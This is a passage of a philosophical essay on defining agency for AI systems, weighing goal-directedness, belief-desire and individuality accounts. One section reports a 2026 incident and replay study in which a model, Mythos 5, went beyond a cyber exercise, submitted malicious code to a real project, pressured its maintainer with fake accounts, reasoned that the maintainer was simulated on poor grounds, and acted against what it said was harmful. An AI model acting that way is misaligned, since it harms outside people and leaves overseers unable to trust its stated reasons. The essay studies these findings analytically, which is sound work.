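Block's conclusion is about intelligence, and it extends to agency only if an agent must weigh options at least sometimes. That premise is plausible for people, but it would exclude bacteria and possibly Frankfurt's spider. Anyone who thinks that the spider acts but the chess table does not would have to find something else that only the spider has, such as Buehler's central coordination. A follower of Dennett would say that this search is pointless, because the table's opponent has the same reasons to treat it as wanting to win as they would with any player that made the same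 moves.

### An adviser and an executor

In the examples so far, a single object shows goal-directed behaviour. Writers on AI safety have pointed out that the abilities an agent needs can also be spread across several systems, with one making plans and another carrying them out.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building an AI that only estimates the probability of various answers to a question. They call it Scientist AI and intend it not to be an agent. But they warn that a user could turn it into one by writing software that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answers and feeds the results back to it.

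The same arrangement could keep a greenhouse at 20 degrees. Every minute, a simple program sends the adviser the latest readings and the question of what someone who wanted the greenhouse at 20 degrees would do next. If the answer is to open the north vent, the program opens it. If the vent jams, the next readings show the problem and the adviser suggests another vent. The temperature stays close to 20 degrees through frosts and heatwaves.

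The adviser and the program are goal-directed as a pair, but neither pursues this outcome alone. The adviser would explain just as readily how to freeze the tomatoes, and it does nothing between questions. The program cannot tell which vent to open, and it too would carry out instructions to freeze the tomatoes.

Someone who thinks goal-directedness is enough can reasonably say that the pair is the agent. Parts of a person's brain do not share the person's goals either, and many people are willing to treat a firm as an agent even when no employee shares its aims. So the case does not refute the view, but the view does imply that connecting a cable can create an agent and unplugging it can destroy one. There may also be no answer to whether a language model is an agent until someone specifies the harness. A laboratory that tested only the adviser would find no goal and would learn little about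 what the pair might do.

### Acting for no purpose

Goals might be necessary for agency even if they are not enough for it. The best counterexamples are things people do idly, such as tapping a foot or fiddling with their hair. *Agentially Controlled Action* treats hair-fiddling as something a person does, though not always intentionally. This differs from coughing, sneezing and blinking, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says people do only "in some minimal sense", since they are usually passive when these occur. Someone who notices that they are tapping a foot can simply stop, which is not true of a sneeze. The tapping also does not seem to aim at anything. If a table leg gets in the way, the person may not bother to move the foot elsewhere.

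Habits are a less convincing counterexample to the claim that an agent's behaviour must be goal-directed. On a Saturday, a driver who means to go to the shops may turn towards the office out of habit. The driver does not have the goal of reaching the office, but the turn does have a goal by Wright's definition, since the habit exists because it got the driver to work in the past. So habits are instead a problem for the claim that an agent must have a goal in mind.

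In 1991 the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse described what she called arational actions, which people do intentionally, out of emotion, and not to achieve anything further. Her examples include a woman who, in a wave of hatred, scratches out the eyes in a photograph of the person she hates, and someone who throws down a tin opener because it will not work. The woman does not believe she is hurting anybody. Philosophers who explain actions by beliefs and desires have tried, with mixed success, to find a belief and a desire that explain what she does.

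Her behaviour is still goal-directed in a thin sense, because if the photograph slips, she holds it down and carries on until the eyes are gone. But she has no purpose beyond the act itself. If completing an action counts as a goal, then every intentional action has one, and requiring a goal excludes hardly anything. If the goal must lie beyond the action, Hursthouse's examples show that action does not require one.

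Di Nucci lists arational, habitual and automatic actions among the challenges to theories that identify actions by their mental causes. Some philosophers use Frankfurt's idea of guidance to explain passive, automatic and habitual actions, but *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) criticises the versions proposed so far and recommends returning to Anscombe.

Wong's two questions suggest a compromise in which goals may be necessary for being an agent, even though an agent can act without one. Foot-tapping can be an action without a goal because the person doing it pursues goals at other times. A creature that only ever tapped its foot, whatever happened around it, would be hard to distinguish from the creature that only twitches.

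### Goal-directedness as one component

Some AI researchers have accepted that goals matter without being the whole of agency. In 2020 Richard Ngo, who works on AI safety, distinguished what designers select a system to do well from what the system itself wants. A game-playing program can be very good at winning without understanding what winning is. For what he called goal-directed agency, he listed six abilities, all of them matters of degree:

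- self-awareness: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning: it considers many possible courses of behaviour, including long ones;
- consequentialism: it chooses among plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale: it takes account of effects that are distant in space or time;
- coherence: its parts work together on the plan it judges best;
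- flexibility: it changes its plans when circumstances change.

A calculator probably has none of these six abilities. Ngo thinks navigation software is consequentialist to a limited extent, because it reroutes drivers around traffic. A thermostat would score close to zero on all six. A chess engine plans and compares outcomes but doesn't represent itself as part of a world. Humans often lack coherence, which is one reason not to make any single ability a strict requirement.

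Ngo did not claim that the list was complete. He chose the abilities to work out which AI systems might seek power as a means to large-scale goals, which is why he included scale. A person who has only small, immediate goals, such as eating lunch, is still an agent by any ordinary standard.

Bengio and colleagues use three "pillars of agency", building on work by David Krueger and Max Tegmark. Affordances are the actions open to a system, which give it the capacity to change the world. Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. Intelligence covers knowledge, learning, memory and reasoning. Each comes in degrees, and a system needs all three to be agentic.

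By itself, their idea of goal-directedness is very undemanding. They say that a classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference, but that one which artificially gives a certain category double weight does. By that standard, an email filter that its developers have tuned to err on the side of calling a message spam is goal-directed. The other two pillars therefore do much of the work of keeping simple systems out. Applied informally to the eight cases, they give these results:

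| Case | Affordances | Goal-directedness | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One switch | Yes, towards the set temperature | None |
| Marble in a bowl | None | None | None |
| Homing torpedo | Steering, and exploding | Yes | Almost none |
| Bacterium | Swimming and turning | Yes | Almost none, beyond a very short memory |
| Chess engine | Moves on a board | Yes, towards winning | High, but only at chess |
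| Chatbot answering one question | One piece of text | Some, from its training and the prompt | High |
| Fixed workflow | Emails and payments at set points | Little beyond what the programmer built in | High, but only for labelling and writing |
| Coding agent | Whatever the harness permits | Yes | High |

The thermostat doesn't qualify as an agent because it lacks intelligence, which seems the right reason. But a thermostat that learned from its mistakes would have all three pillars to a slight degree, so if the pillars are matters of degree, very simple systems again count as minimal agents.

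The requirement of affordances is harder to defend as part of a general definition. Bengio and colleagues say that a person with locked-in syndrome, who is almost completely paralysed, has no affordances and cannot act causally on the world. But many such patients can communicate by moving their eyes. Even a patient who could not communicate might deliberately work through a problem in their head, which is a standard example of a mental action. It would be odd to say that paralysis had stopped them being an agent.

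Bengio and colleagues have a different purpose, which is to assess danger. They claim that an AI needs all three properties to pose the dangers they describe, so that removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of it. An AI that could not affect anything, for example, would be safe in this respect, whatever went on inside it. That supports defining "agentic" as they do for this purpose, but it is a poor reason to think that agency consists of these three properties.

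### Which arguments depend on intuition?

The thermostat argument depends on the intuition that a thermostat is not an agent, which its opponents need not share. Someone who learned the word "agent" from Russell and Norvig's textbook may be willing to apply it to a thermostat, and premise 3 gives them no reason not to. The version of the argument in which the thermostat can learn relies on the same intuition. The argument that goals are unnecessary similarly depends on our willingness to call foot-tapping an action.

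Frankfurt's argument also relies on intuition, though hardly anyone would claim that people dilate their own pupils. Physiology provides some independent support, since partly different parts of the nervous system control deliberate and unnoticed breathing. But it cannot establish which of these parts produce the person's own actions, so the argument still depends on intuition.

A table of chess moves and a program that searches ahead could make the same move in every position, and the greenhouse adviser would work against the tomatoes as readily as for them. Neither point depends on intuition, and anyone could check the second by asking the adviser. The behaviour of a whole system can therefore leave open whether it weighs options and which of its parts is pursuing the goal. A chess opponent can ignore these facts, but they matter to someone trying to decide whether a coding agent, its harness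 or its user deleted the customer's records, unless that person is prepared to say that how the deletion came about makes no difference to whose act it was.

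## Agency as action from beliefs, desires and reasons

If how a deletion came about helps decide whose act it was, we need to know what kind of cause makes something an act. The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the most influential answer. On his account, people act when their reasons cause what they do. A reason is a belief paired with a "pro-attitude", his term for a desire or anything else that inclines someone towards something. For example, someone turns on the kitchen light because they want to eat and believe the light will help them find the fridge.

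As Fourie explains in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), the belief and the pro-attitude must both rationalise the action and cause it. Suppose a man wants exercise and believes that walking to work would provide it, but he walks today only because his car has broken down. His desire for exercise and his belief about walking rationalise the walk, but they did not cause it.

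On Davidson's account, the person whose pupils dilate in the dark is not acting, because no belief or desire of theirs makes the pupils dilate. The homing torpedo does not act either, unless it has beliefs and desires.

### The nervous climber

In 1973 Davidson described a problem for his own account. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and he realises he could do this by loosening his grip. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens.

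The climber's belief and desire give him a reason to let go and cause him to do so, yet he does not let go intentionally. *On deviant causal chains* points out that a simple causal theory wrongly counts this as an action. The philosopher Bill Brewer concludes that it isn't enough for a reason to cause the movement, because the climber must also act *for* that reason. Davidson said that the reason must cause the action in the right way, but doubted that anyone could spell out what that way was.

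Requiring the climber to have formed an intention would solve this case but not a similar one from Frankfurt. A man at a party intends to spill his drink as the signal for a robbery to begin. When the moment comes, this intention makes him so nervous that his hands shake and the drink spills. Although his intention caused the spill, he did not spill the drink intentionally.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency* distinguish this problem, "basic deviance", from an easier one called "consequential deviance", in which someone achieves an intended result by an unplanned route. For example, a man shoots at his rival and misses, but the noise starts a stampede that kills the rival. The usual solution is to compare what happened with his plan, which did not include a stampede. This comparison is less helpful for the spilled drink, which may have spilled just as the man at the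 party had pictured.

Basic deviance has no standard solution. Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop suggest that in these cases the movement is not sensitive to what the agent has in mind. If the climber had thought of loosening only one hand, or of letting the rope out slowly, his nerves would have loosened his grip in much the same way. When people let go of something intentionally, a different intention would have produced a correspondingly different movement.

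Sensitivity might still not be enough. If a doctor read a paralysed man's intentions from a brain scan and moved the man's fingers exactly as he intended, the movements would be fully sensitive to his intentions, but it would be unclear whether he or the doctor had moved them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists some philosophers who think that any attempt to define action in terms of simpler parts will fail. However, most people can tell that the climber's case differs from ordinary letting go, so the lack of an exact definition may not matter much in practice.

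Software could have an accident like the climber's. Suppose a coding agent is looking for a bug and writes in its reasoning that a command would stop the error but also delete the customer's records, so it must not be used. A badly written harness treats the command as a request and runs it. The agent's thought has led to the records being deleted, but even someone who believes that coding agents can act should deny that this was the agent's act. Normally the harness runs whatever command the model requests, and a different request would have had a different result. The harness resembles the doctor in this respect, although it has no intentions that could make the act its own. Engineers can check this part of Davidson's account in the system's logs, but it is much harder to check whether the model has beliefs and desires.

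### Firms and thermostats

Davidson was writing about people. The philosopher Christian List wanted a definition that could also cover firms and machines. According to Fourie, List's intentional agent has three features:

- states that represent how things are;
- states that represent how it would like things to be;
- a capacity to interact with its surroundings on the basis of both.

A large shop seems to qualify as an agent. Its stock records represent what is on the shelves, its sales targets represent what it aims for, and it orders goods in light of both. List thinks firms and states really are agents, because we cannot make sense of their behaviour without treating them as having goals. Manuel Velasquez objects that a firm's actions always originate with its members. He argues that only people, who have conscious minds, literally have beliefs and purposes, and that we only speak of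 a firm "as if" it had them. This objection would apply even more strongly to a coding agent, which has no conscious members, unless the model itself is conscious.

A more immediate problem is that the thermostat also seems to meet List's three conditions. The bend of its metal strip represents the room's temperature, the dial represents the temperature it should be, and the thermostat turns the heating on or off based on both. List could reply that we can make sense of a thermostat without mentioning goals. But then the thermostat is excluded because a simpler explanation will do, as with Dennett's intentional stance, and not because it fails List's three conditions.

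One could instead adopt a stricter account of beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) quotes Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which believing something means being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires, "whatever they are", if the belief were true. A person who believes that the room is cold will light a fire if they want to be comfortable, but not if they want to keep milk fresh. The same belief can combine with many desires, whereas the bent strip in a thermostat only ever operates one switch. This seems a better reason for excluding the thermostat than its simplicity, and it does not depend on which explanations observers find useful.

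### Learning what outcomes are worth

The philosopher Patrick Butlin approaches machine agency through reinforcement learning. He argues that some reinforcement learners are agents because they learn the value of outcomes. In a simple version, the system keeps an estimate *V* of how good something is and corrects it after each attempt:

new *V* = *V* + *α* (*r* − *V*)

where *r* is the reward just received and *α* sets how quickly the system learns. Suppose *α* is 0.5 and a mouse-like system starts with an estimate of 0 for going left. Each time it goes left, it finds cheese worth 1. Its estimate rises to 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.875.

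This estimate could be the value of an action or of an outcome. A system that has learned only that going left is worth 0.875 will keep going left for a while after the cheese has lost its value. A system that has separately learned that left leads to cheese, and that cheese is valuable, can stop as soon as it learns that the cheese is bad. Psychologists use this kind of test to find out whether a rat is pressing a lever out of habit or to get the food. The system that can stop immediately has something like Davidson's pair, with "left leads to cheese" as the belief and the value of cheese as the desire.

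Butlin's approach has the advantage of not requiring human-level sophistication. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, object that a definition requiring beliefs and desires excludes most animals as well as machines. A rat that learns what food is worth may not have beliefs in the full human sense, but it responds to much the same considerations as a person does.

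Copying poses a problem for the requirement that the system has *learned* these values. Engineers copy a trained system's file onto thousands of computers, and none of the copies has learned anything since it started running. This raises the same question as the torpedo that lightning assembled by accident, but in an everyday case. Butlin's defenders could say that a copy inherits its original's learning, much as someone who wakes from sleep keeps what they learned the day before.

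### Intentionality, rationality and explainability

Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, return to Davidson for a definition of AI agency. They think that autonomy and goal-directedness leave out too much of what we recognise as agency in people. The group, which includes the neuroscientist Karl Friston, proposes three criteria:

- intentionality: the system bases its actions on its own beliefs, desires, intentions or plans;
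- rationality: its decisions follow, logically or probabilistically, from its understanding of the world;
- explainability: an observer can explain its actions as effects of those mental states and that understanding.

They argue that a system can meet all three if it works by active inference, a method from theoretical neurobiology. The system holds probabilities for possible states of the world, which serve as its beliefs, and preferences among the things it might observe, which serve as its desires. It then chooses the course of action with the lowest "expected free energy". This quantity is low when the system expects a course of action to bring observations it prefers or to reduce its uncertainty. Because the designers have written out the beliefs and preferences, an observer can trace how these led to the action.

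Explainability doesn't seem to belong among the conditions for agency. Davidson requires that a belief and a desire cause the action, but not that anyone else be able to identify them. People acted for reasons long before anyone could explain how brains work, and a coding agent wouldn't start acting for reasons just because researchers learned to read its internal activity. Explainability does make sense as a condition for trusting a system.

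Wilson and colleagues also treat intentionality too strictly in one respect. They use "intentionality" and "autonomy" somewhat interchangeably, and say that an action on another's behalf is not fully autonomous because it conforms to the other person's mental states. But an employee who posts a letter for their manager still posts it intentionally.

### Empowerment

Wilson and colleagues measure agency by empowerment, the most information that a system's actions can carry about what it will observe afterwards. In symbols:

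empowerment = max over *p*(*a*) of [ H(*O*) − H(*O* | *A*) ]

*A* is the action and *O* is the next observation. H(*O*) is the uncertainty about the observation before the action is known, and H(*O* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are measured in bits, where *n* equally likely possibilities have log₂ *n* bits of uncertainty. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions.

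Suppose a system has three actions that lead to three different observations. The maximum comes from choosing each action a third of the time:

1. Before anyone knows the action, there are three equally likely observations, so H(*O*) = log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits.
2. Anyone who knows the action also knows the observation, so H(*O* | *A*) = 0.
3. Empowerment is 1.58 − 0 = 1.58 bits.

If all three actions lead to one observation, that observation is certain from the start. Empowerment is then 0 − 0 = 0 bits.

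The researchers applied this to a simulated maze with cheese and an electric shock placed at random at opposite ends of a crossbar. The system can go left, go right or visit a cue that reveals where the cheese is. Once it goes left or right, it is trapped and will observe only what it finds there. The researchers set its beliefs by hand to match the maze.

| Where the system is | What it can bring about | Empowerment | Their label |
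|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | Visiting the cue, or an even chance of cheese or shock | 1 bit | Intermediate agency |
| In the left or right arm | The same observation whatever it does | 0 bits | Low agency |
| At the cue | Cheese, shock or the cue again | 1.58 bits | High agency |

At the start, left and right count as one option because the system has no information about which leads to the cheese. Visiting the cue gives it one bit of information and raises the number of effective options from two to three. The system visits the cue without an explicit instruction to seek empowerment, because the method already favours actions that reduce uncertainty. Wilson and colleagues take this as evidence that knowledge gives a system more control.

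The result illustrates that idea well, but it seems to concern influence rather than agency. The system's basic preferences and way of choosing stay the same throughout, yet its "agency" rises from intermediate to high when it walks to the cue, and would drop to zero if it walked into a trap. Similarly, a prisoner whose door has just locked has lost influence over what happens next but is as much an agent as before.

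The score also doesn't depend on why the system chooses an action, because it is the maximum over all the ways the system could choose. A machine that pulled one of three levers at random would score 1.58 bits if each lever produced a different result, and it wouldn't need beliefs or desires to do so. Wilson and colleagues do calculate the score from what the system believes its actions will do, but a system with false beliefs could then score highly while having no influence.

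They recognise that the measure leaves out preferences, and consider an "actual" empowerment that counts only the actions a system would really take. A footballer in front of an open goal, for example, could send the ball anywhere but will shoot. A cheese-loving system that always goes to the cue and then to the cheese scores zero, the lowest score, even though it knows what it wants and how to get it.

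The score also depends on what counts as an observation. In a standard software version of the maze, the system observes its position, any reward and the cue separately, giving 24 possible combinations. Every action then leads to a different set of observations, and empowerment is at its maximum from the first step. Wilson and colleagues simplified the maze partly for this reason, and suggest counting only the observations the system has preferences about.

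The table applies List's definition, Butlin's criterion and empowerment informally to the eight cases.

| Case | List's two kinds of state? | Has it learned the value of outcomes? | Empowerment over its next observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, on a loose reading | No | 1 bit, if the heating reliably changes the reading |
| Marble in a bowl | No | No | 0 bits |
| Homing torpedo | Yes, on a loose reading | No | Above zero |
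| Bacterium | Perhaps, on a loose reading | No | Below 1 bit |
| Chess engine | Yes, about the board | Only if it learned by playing | 4.32 bits at White's first move |
| Chatbot answering one question | Disputed | Perhaps, in training | 0 bits, since it observes nothing after its reply |
| Fixed workflow | Disputed | No, apart from its model's training | 0 bits, if it never learns what its emails did |
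| Coding agent | Disputed | Perhaps, in training | High, since many commands give different results |

White has 20 possible first moves, each leading to a different set of positions, so the chess engine scores log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, far more than the cheese-seeker can reach. An engineer could reduce the coding agent's high score to zero by withdrawing all its permissions, which is an external control. Wilson and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the more empowered a system is, the more its governance must work through its preferences rather than external controls.

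### Beliefs and desires in text files

The table's "disputed" entries turn on whether a language model has beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that many leading theories imply that some systems built around language models do. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville, whose characters Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each character works roughly as follows:

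1. It starts with a description in English of its job, relationships and goals.
2. The program adds everything the character observes to a memory file, also in English.
3. A language model scores the memories for importance and picks out those that are relevant now.
4. The model draws more general conclusions from them, for example about the character's values.
5. It writes a plan for the day, which it can revise as things happen.

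One character began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited residents around the town, asked what activities they would like, and added their answers to the plan. Without that goal, little would have connected its many conversations.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidates for beliefs in this system are sentences in the memory file, and the best candidates for desires are sentences that begin "You desire that". They argue that such sentences meet the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for beliefs and desires because they have meanings, affect what the character does, and mostly fit the generalisations of everyday psychology, such as that people tend to do what they think will get them what they want. The sentences also fit Stalnaker's account if they dispose the character to act in the right ways. But Eric Schwitzgebel thinks that something without conscious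 experience could be at most a borderline believer, and some functionalists would require a believer's internal organisation to resemble a human's.

A shopping list also has a meaning and affects what somebody buys, but nobody would call it a desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that the desire belongs to the whole system, in which the sentence plays the role that a desire plays in a person. This reply is reasonable provided the sentence does play that role, which depends on how the language model responds when the program gives it the sentence. The model could, for example, have a character spend the day fishing even though the character's file says "You desire that the party goes well."

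Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think that language models are not yet agents. They suggest that one way to build an agent might be to combine an architecture like Smallville's with modules like those of Coscientist, a system that plans and runs chemistry experiments. A coding agent is simpler and usually has no separate file of desires. The user's instruction acts somewhat like a desire, and the conversation serves as memory.

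### Sampling and choosing

In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that nothing a language model does is a choice in the sense that matters for moral responsibility. A model gives every possible next token a probability, and a program then usually draws one at random. If the model gives "delete" a probability of 0.7 and "keep" 0.3, the same conversation will sometimes end in deletion and sometimes not. Keshet says that randomness doesn't give the result an author, even though the variation may look like choosing between alternatives.

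He is right about randomness, but few people who think language models can act would base that view on it. The operator can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token. The output then stops varying, but we still don't know whether the model chose to delete the records. Randomly sampling a token does not rule out that something in the model first compared reasons for and against deletion.

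Keshet argues mainly that responsibility requires commitments, and that making a commitment requires both the ability to regard one's actions as one's own and "intrinsic intentionality", or states with a meaning for the system itself. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't is mistaken, but a thermometer that reads 22°C in a colder room is just faulty, because its reading is about temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet holds that language models, like thermometers, lack intrinsic intentionality.

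Even if he is right, it would not follow that they cannot act, just as it does not follow for the dog that stole a sausage. Someone who denies that a coding agent acts at all would also have to argue that acting requires as much as responsibility does.

Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He says that models learn to predict the next token of mostly human text, and that sampling begins only after training. This describes the first stage, but developers also train coding agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own attempts. Keshet also argues that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning for the system. For a coding agent, though, "the tests pass" is also connected to what happens when the harness runs the tests. This connection may not be enough to give the words meaning for the model, but Keshet's argument would have to address it.

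Functionalists object that a state is a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of. If a state in a language model carries information, combines with goals and guides behaviour as beliefs do, they count it as a belief. Keshet replies that equivalence of inputs and outputs does not make a system's states meaningful to it. That is a good reply to someone who looks only at behaviour, but functionalists also consider what happens between input and output, so they can deny that Block's table of prepared conversations thinks. To answer them, Keshet would have to say what is missing from a system whose inner states do everything that beliefs do.

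Keshet's more practical objection is that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without treating either statement as binding. One can test this by comparing a model's statements about an action with what it does.

### A model that called its own attack harmful

An incident in July 2026 led researchers to make that comparison. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI had deliberately left internet access on, that the usual cyber safeguards were off, and that the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and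 created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident with simulated tools. When a task becomes too long for a model to process at once, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. The researchers took a summary from the point when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They made up to 16 edits to it, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person uninvolved in the exercise and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue the task for up to 50 turns or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

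After about four edits on average, the model was more likely than not to answer that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its attack rate did not fall. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers then added a section instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

This is a problem for the idea that a sentence in a text memory is a belief. Mythos 5 could use the information in its summary to answer questions, but the information did not affect the attack as one would expect a belief to. On Stalnaker's definition, a system that believed the maintainer was real and wanted above all to avoid hurting people would have stopped. Either the belief did not guide the system's actions during the task, or the system did not want to avoid hurting people, or it wanted more to complete the exercise.

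The model's reasoning gives some support to the first of these explanations. Mythos 5 often stated, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI from the presence of a file meant for AI coding assistants, though human programmers use those assistants too. Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers recorded, from any model, favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task. But explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of attacking runs, depending on the model.

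Mythos 5's attack may still have been an action, despite the replay results. A smoker who says that smoking will kill them and then lights a cigarette is still acting, though against their own better judgement. On Davidson's account, the attack needs only to have been caused by some belief and desire, and the obvious candidates are a desire to finish the exercise and a belief that attacking would help. The summary could also influence the model, which stopped in 22 of the 25 runs that included an instruction not to attack, although information about whom the attack would hurt had far less effect.

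They do show that this model's answer to a question was a poor guide to what it would do. The answers came from separate runs, so the model may never have judged the attack harmful in the runs where it attacked. The replays also began when the attack was already under way, and people too are worse at reconsidering a plan once they have started on it. The replayed world really was simulated, and a model that suspected this could have called the attack harmful within the story but carried on because it thought nobody would be hurt. The researchers excluded OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from the replays for this reason, but they think the problem did not seriously affect their findings about Mythos 5.

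The mismatch appeared in six of the seven models in the replays. They often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that an attack would harm real people. Models differed much more in a separate test with 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and none for Opus 5.5. When they did not try, Mythos 5 mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, while Opus 5 mostly cited the attack being harmful or out of scope.

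Anthropic's newer models also recognised tests of their conduct more often, and Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement this explains. The results therefore do not establish that Opus 5's judgement governs its behaviour and Mythos 5's does not. A model that refrains because it suspects a test may still be acting on a belief and a desire, but they differ from those of a model that refrains out of concern for the maintainer. Its written reasoning might not reveal which belief and desire it acted on, because a model can give one reason for holding back and act on another, just as the man with the broken-down car could say he was walking for the exercise.

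## Agency as being a distinct individual with goals of its own

Explaining an act by beliefs and desires assumes that they belong to a single individual. For a person, this is rarely in doubt. But when several runs of Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise, it is unclear whether one agent misbehaved several times or several agents misbehaved once each. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think a definition of agency should start by requiring that an agent be a distinct individual, and then that it act on goals of its own.

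### Individuality, asymmetry and norms

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde compared definitions from robotics, computing and biology and looked for what they share. Roughly, an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to goals or norms, in some environment. They turned this into three conditions, each of them necessary and all three together sufficient:

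- individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings, whether or not anyone is watching;
- interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings;
- normativity: the system regulates this activity by norms of its own, so it can succeed or fail.

Individuality is the most unusual of these conditions. A table, a lamp and a computer form a workplace only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. A clock's parts are fastened together, but what belongs to the clock still depends on what people use it for. Barandiaran and colleagues borrow a phrase from the philosopher Hans Jonas, who said that people "accord" an artefact its identity. They also argue that if an agent existed only because an observer had drawn a line around it, the observer, who is also an agent, would need another observer to do the same, and so on. The series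 can stop only at something that defines its own boundary.

The regress argument shows that observers cannot have drawn every agent's boundary. This is not enough to support its intended conclusion, because observers could still have drawn some agents' boundaries.

Interactional asymmetry is harder to define than it looks. One might say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird supplies very little and is still flying somewhere. Statistical measures of influence don't help much either. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it spend almost the whole descent in the same way, with gravity and air resistance in charge. Barandiaran and colleagues locate the difference in the moment before the descent, and express it like this:

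d*S*/d*t* = *F*(*S*, *E*), under conditions *Q*

d*E*/d*t* = *G*(*S*, *E*), under conditions *Q*

Δ*p* = *H*(*S*), for a period *T*, where *p* is part of *Q*

*S* is the state of the agent and *E* the state of its environment. The first two equations treat them alike, since each affects the other. The third includes only the agent's state, not the environment's, and describes how the agent changes some of the conditions under which the two interact. The diver's muscles do this when they take the diver from solid ground into free fall. An agent doesn't have to change these conditions all the time, but it must do so systematically and repeatedly.

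The hand tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease show why agency also requires normativity. The person is an individual and the movement comes from them, but it isn't guided by any norm of their own. When a mother warms her kitten, the warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own norms, but the kitten isn't exercising agency because the mother is the one acting.

### The bacterium and the thermostat

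A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions:

1. Chemical reactions inside the cell make its parts, including the membrane that separates it from the water. The membrane in turn keeps the reactions going. This is its individuality.
2. The cell would fall apart if this stopped, so some things are good for it and others bad. Sugar feeds the reactions, while some poisons break down the membrane. Nobody had to decide this on the cell's behalf.
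3. The cell changes how it meets its surroundings, by swimming to where there is more sugar and absorbing it.

Swimming therefore helps to maintain the bacterium. But the bacterium is passive when water seeps through its membrane, even if this benefits it.

A thermostat arguably meets the asymmetry condition, because it changes the temperature it then responds to. But its case and metal strip hold together equally well whether or not it works. We decide where the thermostat ends, and could just as easily count the boiler and radiators as part of it. We also choose the set temperature. If someone turns the dial from 20 degrees to 35, the people in the room are worse off, but nothing is better or worse for the thermostat. This gives the word "own" in Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda" a fairly exact meaning.

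### Why language models fall short

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the same test to language models and conclude that the models fail on individuality and normativity and partly fail on asymmetry.

People build and maintain a model, and running it does not change it. It is also hard to say whether the system would be the text passing through, the network that transforms the text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. As for norms, developers choose the error score that the model is trained to reduce, and the model does not decay when it answers badly. Barandiaran and Almendros add that models can often find mistakes in their earlier text when asked, but never do so unprompted.

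Barandiaran and Almendros are less strict about asymmetry. A prompt starts the model, and each step follows from the text so far. But the model's output becomes part of that text, and engineers have added memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other models to work with. They compare the result to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to guide his actions. They think such additions make the model more of a source of what happens, though still not an agent.

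Their remark about mistakes does not fit coding agents well. When a test fails, a coding agent usually tries something else without anyone telling it that it was wrong. The harness does show it the result, but a person also needs to see a mistake to correct it. Their point about what failure does to the system is stronger. A bacterium that never finds sugar dies, whereas a coding agent that never passes its tests runs out of turns, and the next job starts with the same weights.

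| Case | Marks itself off? | Active source? | Norms of its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Arguably | No, the owner sets the dial |
| Marble in a bowl | No | No | No |
| Homing torpedo | No | Yes, it steers itself | No, the navy chose the target |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chess engine | No | Only once someone gives it a position | No, people made the rules |
| Chatbot answering one question | No | Slightly, since its own words guide the next ones | No |
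| Fixed workflow | No | Slightly, at points the programmer chose | No |
| Coding agent | No, or not clearly | Partly | Disputed |

### Must an agent be alive?

One might suspect that the test is biased towards cells. If someone defines agency by what is special about cells, it is no surprise that cells pass and computers fail.

However, Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* points out that the conditions do not mention life, and argues that they can apply to groups and to people combined with machines. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the organisation they describe is not restricted to organisms. In people, Barandiaran and Almendros find it in habits as well as in metabolism. A person's habits support one another and survive by being practised, and this gives rise to norms, as metabolism does. For example, someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right,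 though her biological survival does not depend on it.

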